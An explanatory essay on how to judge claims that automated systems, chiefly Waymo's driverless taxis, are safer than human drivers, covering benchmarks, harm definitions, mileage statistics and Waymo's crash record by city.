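# What Evidence Should Convince the Public That an Automated System Is Safer Than People

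## What "safer than people" can mean

Automated systems now drive taxis in several American cities, help doctors read medical scans and fly parts of most airline flights. The companies that build these systems often say they do this work more safely than people, and regulators, patients and passengers have to decide whether to believe it. Driverless taxis are the best place to start because Waymo, which runs them in the United States, publishes its crashes and mileage. Waymo reports that, through June 2026, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November 2026, California barred the same cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

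Both statements can be true, because the 95% figure comes from surface streets and the ban concerns freeways. The figure is also based on crashes, and Waymo says the incidents near a construction site on Highway 101 involved no collisions or injuries (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

"Safer than people" is incomplete until someone specifies which people, which harm, the unit of comparison (a mile, a trip, a patient), and the operating conditions. Engineers call these conditions the "operational design domain", meaning the roads, speeds, weather and places for which a system has approval. Any of these four choices can change the size of the difference between the system and people, and some can reverse which appears safer.

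### Which people

Most published comparisons use the average driver. That average takes in people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and a small amount of very bad driving can account for a large part of it. An invented city shows how much this can matter. People there drive 100 million miles a year, and for 10 million of those miles the driver is drunk or distracted. (The sums charge each crash to a single driver, which real crashes rarely allow.)

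| Who drives | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles | Injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, attentive people | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Drunk or distracted people | 10 | 22 | 220 |
| All people | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Automated system, if it drove every mile | 100 | 3 | 300 |

An automated car could have 25% fewer crashes than the average driver and still have 50% more than a sober, attentive one. Someone who never drinks or uses a phone at the wheel can't tell from the claim "25% safer than the average driver" whether the car is safer than their own driving.

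Now suppose that the system takes over only 10 million miles. If its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, 220 crashes become 30, and the city's total falls from 400 to 210. If they are sober commuters, 20 crashes become 30, and the total rises to 410. When a share *s* of the replaced miles would have been drunk or distracted driving, the replaced drivers would have crashed 2 + 20*s* times per million miles. The system crashes 3 times per million miles, so it makes the city safer only if *s* is more than 5%.

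The bigger a system's advantage, the less it matters which people it is compared with. A system 80% below the city's average would have 0.8 crashes per million miles, which is also fewer than the sober drivers have. We lack the data to say how real sober, attentive drivers compare with the average. Waymo compares its cars with all drivers in the areas where they operate, because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. In its studies of collision avoidance, it also uses a stricter reference, a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It cannot easily turn that reference into a crash rate, because there is no readily available figure for how many miles people drive in that state. It also cannot compare its cars with taxi and ride-hailing drivers, whose work they most directly take over, because no public source gives both crashes and miles for those drivers.

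The baseline also depends on the vehicles people drive. By Tesla's figures, its driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), travels about 5.1 million miles per major collision, roughly seven times the US benchmark of 0.7 million. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), that advantage shrinks to 1.7 times once the comparison accounts for the many older cars that have no safety technology. A similar correction made little difference to Waymo's result in a study of insurance claims, where its reduction in bodily injury claims was 92% against all vehicles and 90% against recent models. Because the effect varies this much, no single adjustment works for every claim about the average driver, and the comparison has to be redone for each system.

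Regulators have begun to choose a competent driver, rather than the average one, as the benchmark. The first global rules for automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, require a system to match or exceed a "competent human driver", as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). If "competent" means sober and attentive, the system in the invented city fails this test, even though it would prevent 100 injury crashes a year if it drove every mile. The phrase also leaves much open to interpretation. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a proposal on how to read the rules, would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the idea of a "competent and careful" driver, and would let manufacturers apply it differently.

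### Which harm

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research group, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Per mile, the cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes (serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. Both figures cover the same cars and miles, and differ only in which crashes the researchers counted.

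The definition of a harm can also make a system look safer than it is. Counting serious injuries but not deaths would favor a system whose rare crashes tended to kill people, so Waymo counts the two together. Counting only injured occupants would favor a taxi that often drives empty, so Waymo uses the worst injury to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. Crash counts also miss some dangerous behavior. If a car drives into a construction zone and hits nobody, its crash rate falls slightly, because the miles are counted and no crash is recorded.

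Medicine has the same problem. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52 (15%). The error harmed 43 of the 52, but the harm was major (death, permanent disability or a near life-threatening event) in only five. A diagnostic program could halve the number of errors without preventing the major harm to those five patients.

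### How often people fail, and per what

A human benchmark is the rate of crashes or errors among people who do the same task in comparable conditions. The broadest current figures come in three different units:

- **Roads:** an estimated 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). NHTSA is the federal road safety agency.
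- **Diagnosis:** up to 15% of diagnoses are inaccurate, delayed or wrong, by the estimate of Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues in *The economics of diagnostic safety*, a 2025 working paper from the OECD.
- **Airlines:** there were 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million flights, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association.

None of these figures measures human error alone. Some patients have such an unusual form of a disease that nobody could fairly blame the doctor. Airport facilities, such as rigid obstacles near runways, contributed to 16% of the airline accidents. Airline pilots also work with a great deal of automation, so their record reflects both people and machines. The figures are the right baseline for judging a replacement because they describe outcomes while people are in charge, but we shouldn't assume that a machine could prevent every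 bad outcome they include.

A safety record can look very different depending on whether harm is counted per year or per visit. One study estimated that misdiagnosis causes nearly 800,000 deaths and permanent disabilities a year in the United States. For the same errors, the researchers put the chance of serious harm after a health care visit below 0.1%, according to CRICO's *Diagnostic Errors Linked to Nearly 800 000 Deaths or Cases*.

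Airline accident rates can be measured per flight or per hour. According to IATA, the most common accidents in 2025 were planes scraping their tails on the runway, landing gear problems, planes running off the runway and damage on the ground. Nearly all of these happen around takeoff and landing, and a twelve-hour flight has one takeoff and one landing, just like a one-hour flight. Long flights therefore look much safer per hour than short ones, even if both are flown equally well.

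A driverless taxi's crash rate per mile can fall even though its passengers are no safer. If the taxi avoids a difficult four-mile route by taking an easier six-mile one, and has exactly as many crashes per trip as before, its crash rate per mile falls by a third.

Waymo also warns against comparing crashed vehicles per mile for driverless cars with crashes per mile for people. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but two crashed vehicles. Now suppose a driverless car travels 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, which gives one crashed vehicle in 100 miles. The two people had the same rate of crashed vehicles, but the mismatched comparison makes the driverless car look twice as dangerous. This error is a real risk because official summaries often list crashes. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported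 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

### Which operating conditions

Human crash rates vary widely by place. In NHTSA's estimates for 2025, the death rate per 100 million miles ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The human benchmark that Waymo uses for serious-injury crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco. A system with a rate of 0.20 in both cities would have about half the human rate in San Francisco and twice the human rate in Phoenix.

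To make the comparison fairer, Waymo weights its benchmark of human crash rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages. Its cities also get little snow, so its results don't show how safely its cars drive in snow.

The human benchmark varies even more in diagnosis. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Report highlights public health impact of serious harms from diagnostic error* puts the average error rate for the most dangerous conditions at 11.1%, with a range from 1.5% for heart attacks to 62% for spinal abscesses. A program that was wrong 5% of the time would make far fewer errors than doctors on spinal abscesses but more than three times as many on heart attacks.

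Regulations do not always specify which human driving a system should be compared with. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares two rules that both use human driving as the baseline. The European Union's rule for automated vehicles ties that baseline to the system's own operating conditions, but UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, does not. Without that requirement, a manufacturer could compare a system that drives only on easy roads with people who drive on all roads.

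### Supervised automation and automated driving systems

The comparison also depends on the kind of automation. Many cars on sale today have supervised automation, in which the car steers and brakes while a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. General Motors' Super Cruise, Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's FSD (Supervised) work this way. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's taxis, does all the driving within stated conditions, with no person supervising.

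On the scale from SAE International, an engineering body, supervised automation is Level 2 and Waymo's cars are Level 4. Level 3 cars, which are very rare, drive themselves in some conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must respond when the car signals for help. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions, but none exists.

A supervised system's crash record reflects how the software and the person watching it perform together. When the person grabs the wheel and prevents a crash, the record improves even though the software was about to fail. The two can also do worse than one would hope, because watching a machine is monotonous and, as IIHS notes, many drivers trust the technology too much. We therefore can't tell from the record how the software would do alone. To learn that, we need data from miles driven with no human driver in the car, which Waymo calls "rider-only"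 miles. Even on those miles, a Waymo car in an unusual situation can contact a remote worker for more information about its surroundings.

### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about automation constantly shift between three questions: whether a system is in fact safer than people, whether the evidence so far shows that it is, and whether people accept it. The last depends on attitudes and decisions, including those of regulators. A good answer to one question can be mistaken for an answer to another.

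*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that people want automated systems to be much safer than human drivers before they accept them. It also argues that "safer than the average human driver" fails as a slogan because most people rate their own driving as above average. Some of that is surely overconfidence, but most drivers can in fact be safer than average. In the invented city, sober and attentive people do 90% of the driving, and all of it is safer than average.

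Waymo distinguishes "safer" from "safe enough". It says that its crash comparison does not establish what level of safety is reasonable, and that it makes that judgment before each release with the help of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California's order was a judgment about what is safe enough on one type of road, so neither the order nor the 95% figure refutes the other.

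A system can also be safer than people without anyone outside the company being able to tell. IIHS counted ten police-reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another driverless taxi company, but Zoox does not publish its mileage, so nobody else can work out a crash rate. Waymo does publish its mileage, and the institute's president, David Harkey, concluded that its cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In the same statement, he said that the federal data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

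Even with all miles counted, the evidence is much stronger for some harms than for others. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. At the 2025 national rate, which includes freeways, about three people would die over that distance. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a difference.

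## How many miles it takes to prove a car safer

People in the United States drive about 92 million miles for every road death, so a short record without deaths is very weak evidence of safety. A car five times as deadly as the average driver would have a 58% chance of completing its first 10 million miles without a death.

### A clean record, and a record with one death

Statisticians usually treat crashes as a Poisson process, a model in which events happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, a fleet that drives n miles should expect λn deaths, and the probability of exactly k deaths is

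P(k) = e^(−λn) · (λn)^k / k!

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and a skeptic thinks it is no safer than the average driver. If the skeptic is right, λ is 1.09 per 100 million miles (the US rate in 2013), and the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). By convention, statisticians reject the skeptic's view once that chance falls to 5%, and call the result "95% confidence". Solving for n gives

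n = −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 275 million miles.

Because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, a clean record has to last about three times the average distance between human deaths.

If one death occurs, the relevant chance becomes that of one death or none, which is e^(−λn) · (1 + λn). This falls to 5% at about 435 million miles, so a single death means the fleet must drive another 160 million miles. A second death raises the total to 578 million.

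A fleet that is safer than human drivers can still fail this test through bad luck. The table gives the chance of passing for a fleet with 20% fewer deaths and for one with 80% fewer.

| Deaths allowed | Miles needed | Chance of passing if 20% safer | Chance of passing if 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 9% | 55% |
| 1 | 435 million | 11% | 75% |
| 2 | 578 million | 12% | 87% |

Statisticians call this chance the power of a test. They often ask for at least 80%, which the much safer fleet reaches at 578 million miles. The slightly safer fleet remains far below 80% at these distances.

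### Kalra and Paddock's three questions

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, carried out the best-known calculation of this kind at RAND, an American research institute. They took the human rates for 2013 and asked three questions:

1. How far must automated cars drive without any failure to show that their failure rate is no higher than people's?
2. How far must they drive for us to know their failure rate to within 20%?
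3. If they are in truth 20% better than people, how far must they drive to show that they are better at all?

The first three rows below give their answers, all at 95% confidence. The last row extends the exact Poisson calculation above to a car that is 80% better.

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, rate no higher than people's | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
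| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show an improvement, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| Show an improvement, if truly 80% better | 578 million | 8.2 million | 3.3 million |

The 8.8 billion figure comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate. A count of x events varies by chance by roughly the square root of x, so estimating the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. A safer car would have to drive farther to reach that count, which makes its death rate harder to measure. With 80% fewer deaths per mile, the same precision would take 44 billion miles.

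Kalra and Paddock give two figures for detecting the 20% improvement, 5 billion miles and 11 billion miles, and people quote both. Over 5 billion miles, there would be about 54 deaths at the human rate and about 43 at the safer car's rate. Luck can easily hide a gap of that size, so the test would have only a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, the figure in the paper's summary table. An engineering.com article, *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, misreported the 5 billion miles as 500 billion, though the 225 years it gave for the test fits 5 billion.

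Those years are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or about 22 million miles a year. That fleet would need 12.5 years to drive even the 275 million miles without a death, and more than 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before they put cars on sale.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called the calculation of centuries "just silly" in a 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list. He objected that it assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025), a professor at City St George's, University of London, defended the calculation on the grounds that Kalra and Paddock wanted to know whether a car is safe enough to release in large numbers.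 A company with 100,000 driverless cars on the road has either answered that question already or released the cars without an answer. He compared this with airliners. Most types turn out to have low accident rates, but the authority certifying a new type has to judge whether that one will.

Waymo's growth gives some support to each side. Waymo had driven more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. The increase is about 17 million miles a month, so what would have taken 12.5 years would now take 16 months. But nearly all of those miles came after regulators had let the cars onto public roads, so regulators could not have used them to make that decision. And at this pace, 11 billion miles would still take more than 50 years.

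### Bigger improvements need fewer miles

The number of miles needed to show an improvement rises steeply as the improvement gets smaller. In Kalra and Paddock's formula, if a car's failure rate is lower than that of human drivers by a fraction A, the miles needed are proportional to (1 − A) / A². Showing a 20% improvement in the death rate takes 11 billion miles, and showing a 5% improvement takes 215 billion.

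For an 80% improvement, the same formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a car with no deaths needs 275 million. The formula approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected count is above 30. A car with 80% fewer deaths would have an expected count of 0.4 over 177 million miles. The exact calculation gives the 578 million in the table.

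Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, made this complaint about RAND's estimate and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, all in the billions of miles. He used an exact method for records of zero to ten fatal crashes and concluded that "only millions" of miles are typically enough. Sweden was an exception, at 1.9 billion, because its human drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because RAND's own 275 million is also "only millions", and its 11 billion is for a small improvement, where the expected count is about 99 deaths and the normal curve works well. Billions of miles are needed to prove a car slightly safer than people, but far fewer are enough if it is much safer.

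The required distance also depends on what one is trying to prove. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which requires showing only that the car is no worse than people by more than a small margin. If regulators accepted a 10% margin and the car was actually 20% better than people, Kalra and Paddock's formula would give about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

In 2016, Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars* reported Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would be too few to support any statistical conclusion about safety. That was right for deaths and for modest improvements in other outcomes, but 10 million miles can be enough to show a large drop in injuries. Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026. At the human crash rate Waymo uses for the city, they would have had about 56 crashes with an injury, but they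 had seven. If the cars were no safer than people, the chance of seven or fewer would be far below one in a billion.

The figures for serious injuries in Atlanta look better but are much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction because its cars had no serious-injury crashes there. At the human rate, they would be expected to have only 1.9 such crashes, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having none.

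### What 271 million miles can show

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had been in about 183 crashes with an injury across its five cities. The human benchmark, which Waymo draws from local police records, predicts about 1,024. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 predicted by the benchmark, and the interval for that reduction is about 85% to 99%. Errors in the benchmark would widen both ranges, but chance alone cannot explain gaps this large.

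At the 2025 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 272 million miles, almost exactly the distance Waymo had driven. An automated system would have to drive that far without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Waymo's record does include a death, however. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car that was turning into a parking lot. The rider was thrown into the path of another car and died in the hospital.

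That death should count against Waymo even if its car was blameless, because the national rate also includes deaths in which a driver did nothing wrong, and removing such deaths from only one side would make the comparison unfair. Even if this was Waymo's only death, a fleet exactly as deadly as the average driver would have one death or none over the same distance about 20% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's death rate would run from 99% below the national rate to 87% above it.

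The serious-injury figures include deaths, but they can't show on their own whether Waymo's cars reduce deaths. If all three of Waymo's crashes in that category had been fatal, the reduction in such crashes would still be 95%, but the number of deaths would be about what the national rate predicts.

To infer from the injury figures that Waymo also reduces deaths, we have to assume that its serious crashes are no more likely to kill than people's are. There is a decent case for this, since Waymo points out that speeding, drunk or distracted drivers and unbelted passengers are leading factors in fatal crashes, and that it designed its system to avoid or reduce all of them. But a machine may fail in ways that people don't, and some of those failures could be unusually deadly. Given the injury figures, a large fall in deaths is more likely than not, but we can't yet confirm it from the death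 count.

### Letting earlier evidence count

The calculations so far use only a car's miles and its failures. In them, "95% confidence" means that a car no safer than people would have had at most a 5% chance of such a good record. Many readers wrongly take it to mean that the car has a 95% probability of being safer.

To get a probability of that kind, we need Bayesian inference. An assessor begins with a prior, a degree of belief based on evidence from before the road test, and updates it as the miles come in. A full prior has to assign a probability to every possible death rate, and nobody has grounds for that much detail. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a conservative version, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% sure that this car is at least 100 times safer than people".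 Of all the priors that fit this statement, the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable conclusion.

Suppose a car drives 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the car is excellent, which is odds of 9 to 1. The least favorable assumption about the other 10% is that the car is just barely as deadly as the average driver, since a much deadlier car would soon cause a death. Over 69 million miles, an excellent car will almost certainly have no deaths, and a car as deadly as people has about a 47% chance of having none. Dividing 9 by 0.47 gives odds of about 19 to 1, which is a probability of 95%. This assessor therefore needs only 69 million miles to be 95% sure, a quarter of RAND's 275 million.

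An assessor who starts out 10% sure needs 476 million miles. By the same formula, one who starts out 50% sure needs 273 million, almost exactly RAND's figure, and one who starts out 95% sure needs none.

The obvious objection is that the answer depends on the prior, and the company selling the car will have a favorable one. Strigini, one of Zhao's co-authors, agrees that the prior matters, writing that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily on what confidence you can have before it". But he argues that some prior confidence is realistic, because nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions. The classical method avoids the argument about priors only by treating a carefully engineered car and a recklessly built prototype alike if they have the same driving record.

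The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues admit that engineers cannot yet prove machine-learned driving software correct. They suggest basing the prior on a simpler safety system that monitors the learned software and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a system by established methods and look up how often similar systems later turned out to have faults.

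But stopping is not always safe. Understanding AI also describes a Waymo car that strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. Two vehicles collided as one of them tried to get around it, and a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. An engineer could verify that a car will always stop when told to and still be wrong about whether it should stop. Justifying a 90% prior that a car is 100 times safer than people therefore takes much more evidence than a well-tested emergency stop.

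The conservative method also allows a low mileage requirement only while there have been no deaths. If one death occurs, the formula of Zhao and colleagues raises the optimistic assessor's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, well above the classical 435 million. An assessor who believed the car would almost never kill has to treat a death as strong evidence that this belief was wrong. Part of the increase comes from the worst-case rule, which assumes that an excellent car would be close to perfect, so a less extreme assumption would make the increase smaller. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) similarly finds that each failure means significantly more testing when test outcomes may depend on one another. It also finds that an assessor who starts with too little confidence gains nothing from testing, because even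 good results will eventually lower that confidence.

If a car has at least one death in its record, Bayesian analysis does not easily make up for a shortage of miles. It is more useful for showing a regulator which belief a company is relying on, so that the two can argue about the evidence for it.

### New software and new cities

Every calculation above assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but both change. Developers fix faults during a long test, so the car at the end differs from the one at the start, and Kalra and Paddock warned that this may add to the miles required. The human benchmark can also change. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, although the estimate for 2025 is almost the same as the 2013 rate.

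Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon begin driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa, and had begun testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. How much should 271 million miles driven in other cities, mostly in other vehicles and with earlier software, count as evidence of how safe those cars are?

Zhao and colleagues work through this problem with an old version and a new one. The same calculation applies to an old city and a new one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the optimistic assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles carry over and the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed.

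As that last result shows, a small doubt about an update can add more miles to the requirement than the earlier record saved. The assessor can't avoid this by discarding the old miles and starting again with a 69-million-mile target, because that target requires a 90% belief that the new version itself is excellent. In this example the assessor has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

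Old miles can count for much less than new ones, even when driving conditions become easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, with its software unchanged. In the paper's example, 1,000 old driving situations without a failure count as much as about 120 new ones. A taxi company that expands usually faces at least some harder conditions, such as Denver's snow, so its old miles may count for even less. The paper leaves software changes to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that, for machine-learned components, data from earlier versions probably cannot support a claim about a new one, because engineers cannot explain what the models have learned and so cannot tell what an update has changed.

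Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that splitting them by release would leave too few miles in each group for a meaningful test, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of features such as automatic emergency braking. It adds that recent miles dominate the total, and because its fleet has grown, more than half of the 271 million miles do date from after September 2025. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure how the service has affected safety so far, but Waymo relies on its safety case to judge the next release.

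The results from different cities are a better reply to the skeptics. In all five, Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, from 65% fewer in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco. The reduction was 87% in Atlanta, which was new to the comparison and had relatively few miles. This is direct evidence that the system's advantage has carried over to new places, which was only an assumption in the theoretical examples. The evidence covers surface streets in five warm or mild cities, so it supports a prediction about Tampa better than one about Denver in January. Waymo also expands in stages. Its first driverless passengers in a new city are employees, and it began testing the IONIQ 5 with a specialist on board.

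Frequent, less serious harms can also reveal a bad update quickly. Waymo's cars drive 17 million miles a month and now have two or three injury crashes a week. If an update made the whole fleet as crash-prone as people, that number would rise to about 15, and the company would know within days. Serious injuries would take a month or two to reveal the change. Deaths would take far longer, because even at the national rate the fleet would have only about one every five months. If an update made only fatal crashes more common, Waymo could replace it with the next version before there were enough deaths to reveal the problem.

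## Crash records of driverless cars

Deaths involving driverless cars are still too few to compare with the human rate, but less serious crashes are common enough to compare. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report a crash if their automated driving system was on within 30 seconds of it. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. It did not ask how many miles the cars drive, so most of what we know about their crash rates concerns Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

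### How to build a fair comparison

Comparing all reported crashes of driverless cars with only the police-reported crashes of people is badly misleading. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, found 372 reported crashes of driverless Waymo cars on public roads from 2021 to 2024, or 7.4 per million miles over about 50 million miles. People in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars seem to crash 83% more often. But when the researchers counted only the crashes that a person would have reported to the police, 64 remained, and Waymo's rate was 68% lower than people's.

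The raw count is so high because companies had to report almost any kind of contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. People rarely call the police about such minor collisions.

One remedy is to estimate how many minor crashes people never report and add them to the human crash count. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), whose six authors all work for Waymo, uses this method. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property never reach police records. A study that recorded drivers with cameras and sensors put the share at 84%. The first estimate means multiplying the recorded crashes by 2.5, and the second by more than six. The national human rate for crashes with any damage or injury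 is then 8.9 per million miles by the first estimate and 19.8 by the second. Waymo's rate of 7.4 would be either 17% or 62% lower than the human rate, which is too wide a range to be much use.

A change in the federal reporting rule has ended this comparison. Since June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 in damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car striking something. They must therefore report a minor scrape with another car if the driverless car did the striking, but may not have to if it was struck. Waymo (2025) dropped the comparison, noting that no human crash data has a threshold that depends on which car struck the other.

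Comparisons are more reliable when they use outcomes that both sets of records capture in much the same way, such as an injury or an airbag opening. Scanlon and colleagues advise against counting towed vehicles, because people generally have a car towed when it can't be driven, while a driverless car may need a tow for a broken sensor.

The next steps after adjusting for severity are to adjust for place, road type and unreported crashes. The table shows the human benchmark for San Francisco at each step. The last figure is the benchmark Waymo uses now, and the others come from Scanlon and colleagues, who used records from 2022.

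| Which human crashes count | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|
| All police-reported crashes | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 4.39 |
| Surface streets only | 5.86 |
| Crashes with a reported injury only | 3.98 |
| Adding injury crashes that people did not report | 5.82 |
| Weighting toward the areas where Waymo drives most | 6.71 |

The human crash rate excludes freeways because Waymo's passenger service did not yet operate on them. This raises the human rate, since people crash less often per mile on freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so the researchers divide the number of recorded injury crashes by 0.68, the share that is reported.

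Every step except the switch to injury crashes, which applies to both Waymo and human drivers, raises the human rate and so makes Waymo look safer by comparison. That is a reason for suspicion, but each step has a good justification, and the conclusion doesn't depend on the most debatable ones. Waymo's rate of injury crashes in San Francisco is 0.67 per million miles, which is 90% below the final benchmark and 83% below the benchmark of 3.98 before the last two steps. Across all five of Waymo's cities, without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's rate would be about 74% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

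The last step, dividing by miles, is easy to get wrong. Scanlon and colleagues name five earlier papers that compared crashes per mile for people with crashed vehicles per mile for automated cars, a mismatch that makes an automated fleet look worse than it is. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for such studies, advises against reporting miles per crash, because equal gains in that measure can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash cuts crashes by 50%, while going from 750,000 to a million cuts them by 25%.

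### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and mileage, and the confidence intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Human benchmark, same distance | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
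| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |

The comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare and plans to report them separately. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human freeway benchmarks for that purpose.

Waymo includes fatal crashes in all three rows but gives no separate figure for them. Human benchmarks are available for fatal crashes too. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives rates for 50 American urban areas.

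The results by city are less even.

| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes: Waymo / benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) | Serious-injury crashes: Waymo / benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 / 180 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 / 553 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 / 167 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 / 68 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 3.6 |
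| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 / 56 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 1.9 |

Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. Most of the difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes from the benchmarks, either because people crash much more in San Francisco or because the benchmark there overstates how often they crash.

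The serious-injury results are statistically significant in each of Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. In Austin and Atlanta, the expected number of serious-injury crashes is too small for a record of zero to prove much.

Waymo's cars avoid some kinds of crash far better than others. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72, and seven crashes that injured pedestrians instead of 93. But they had 88 rear-end injury crashes instead of 169, a reduction of only 48%. A car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

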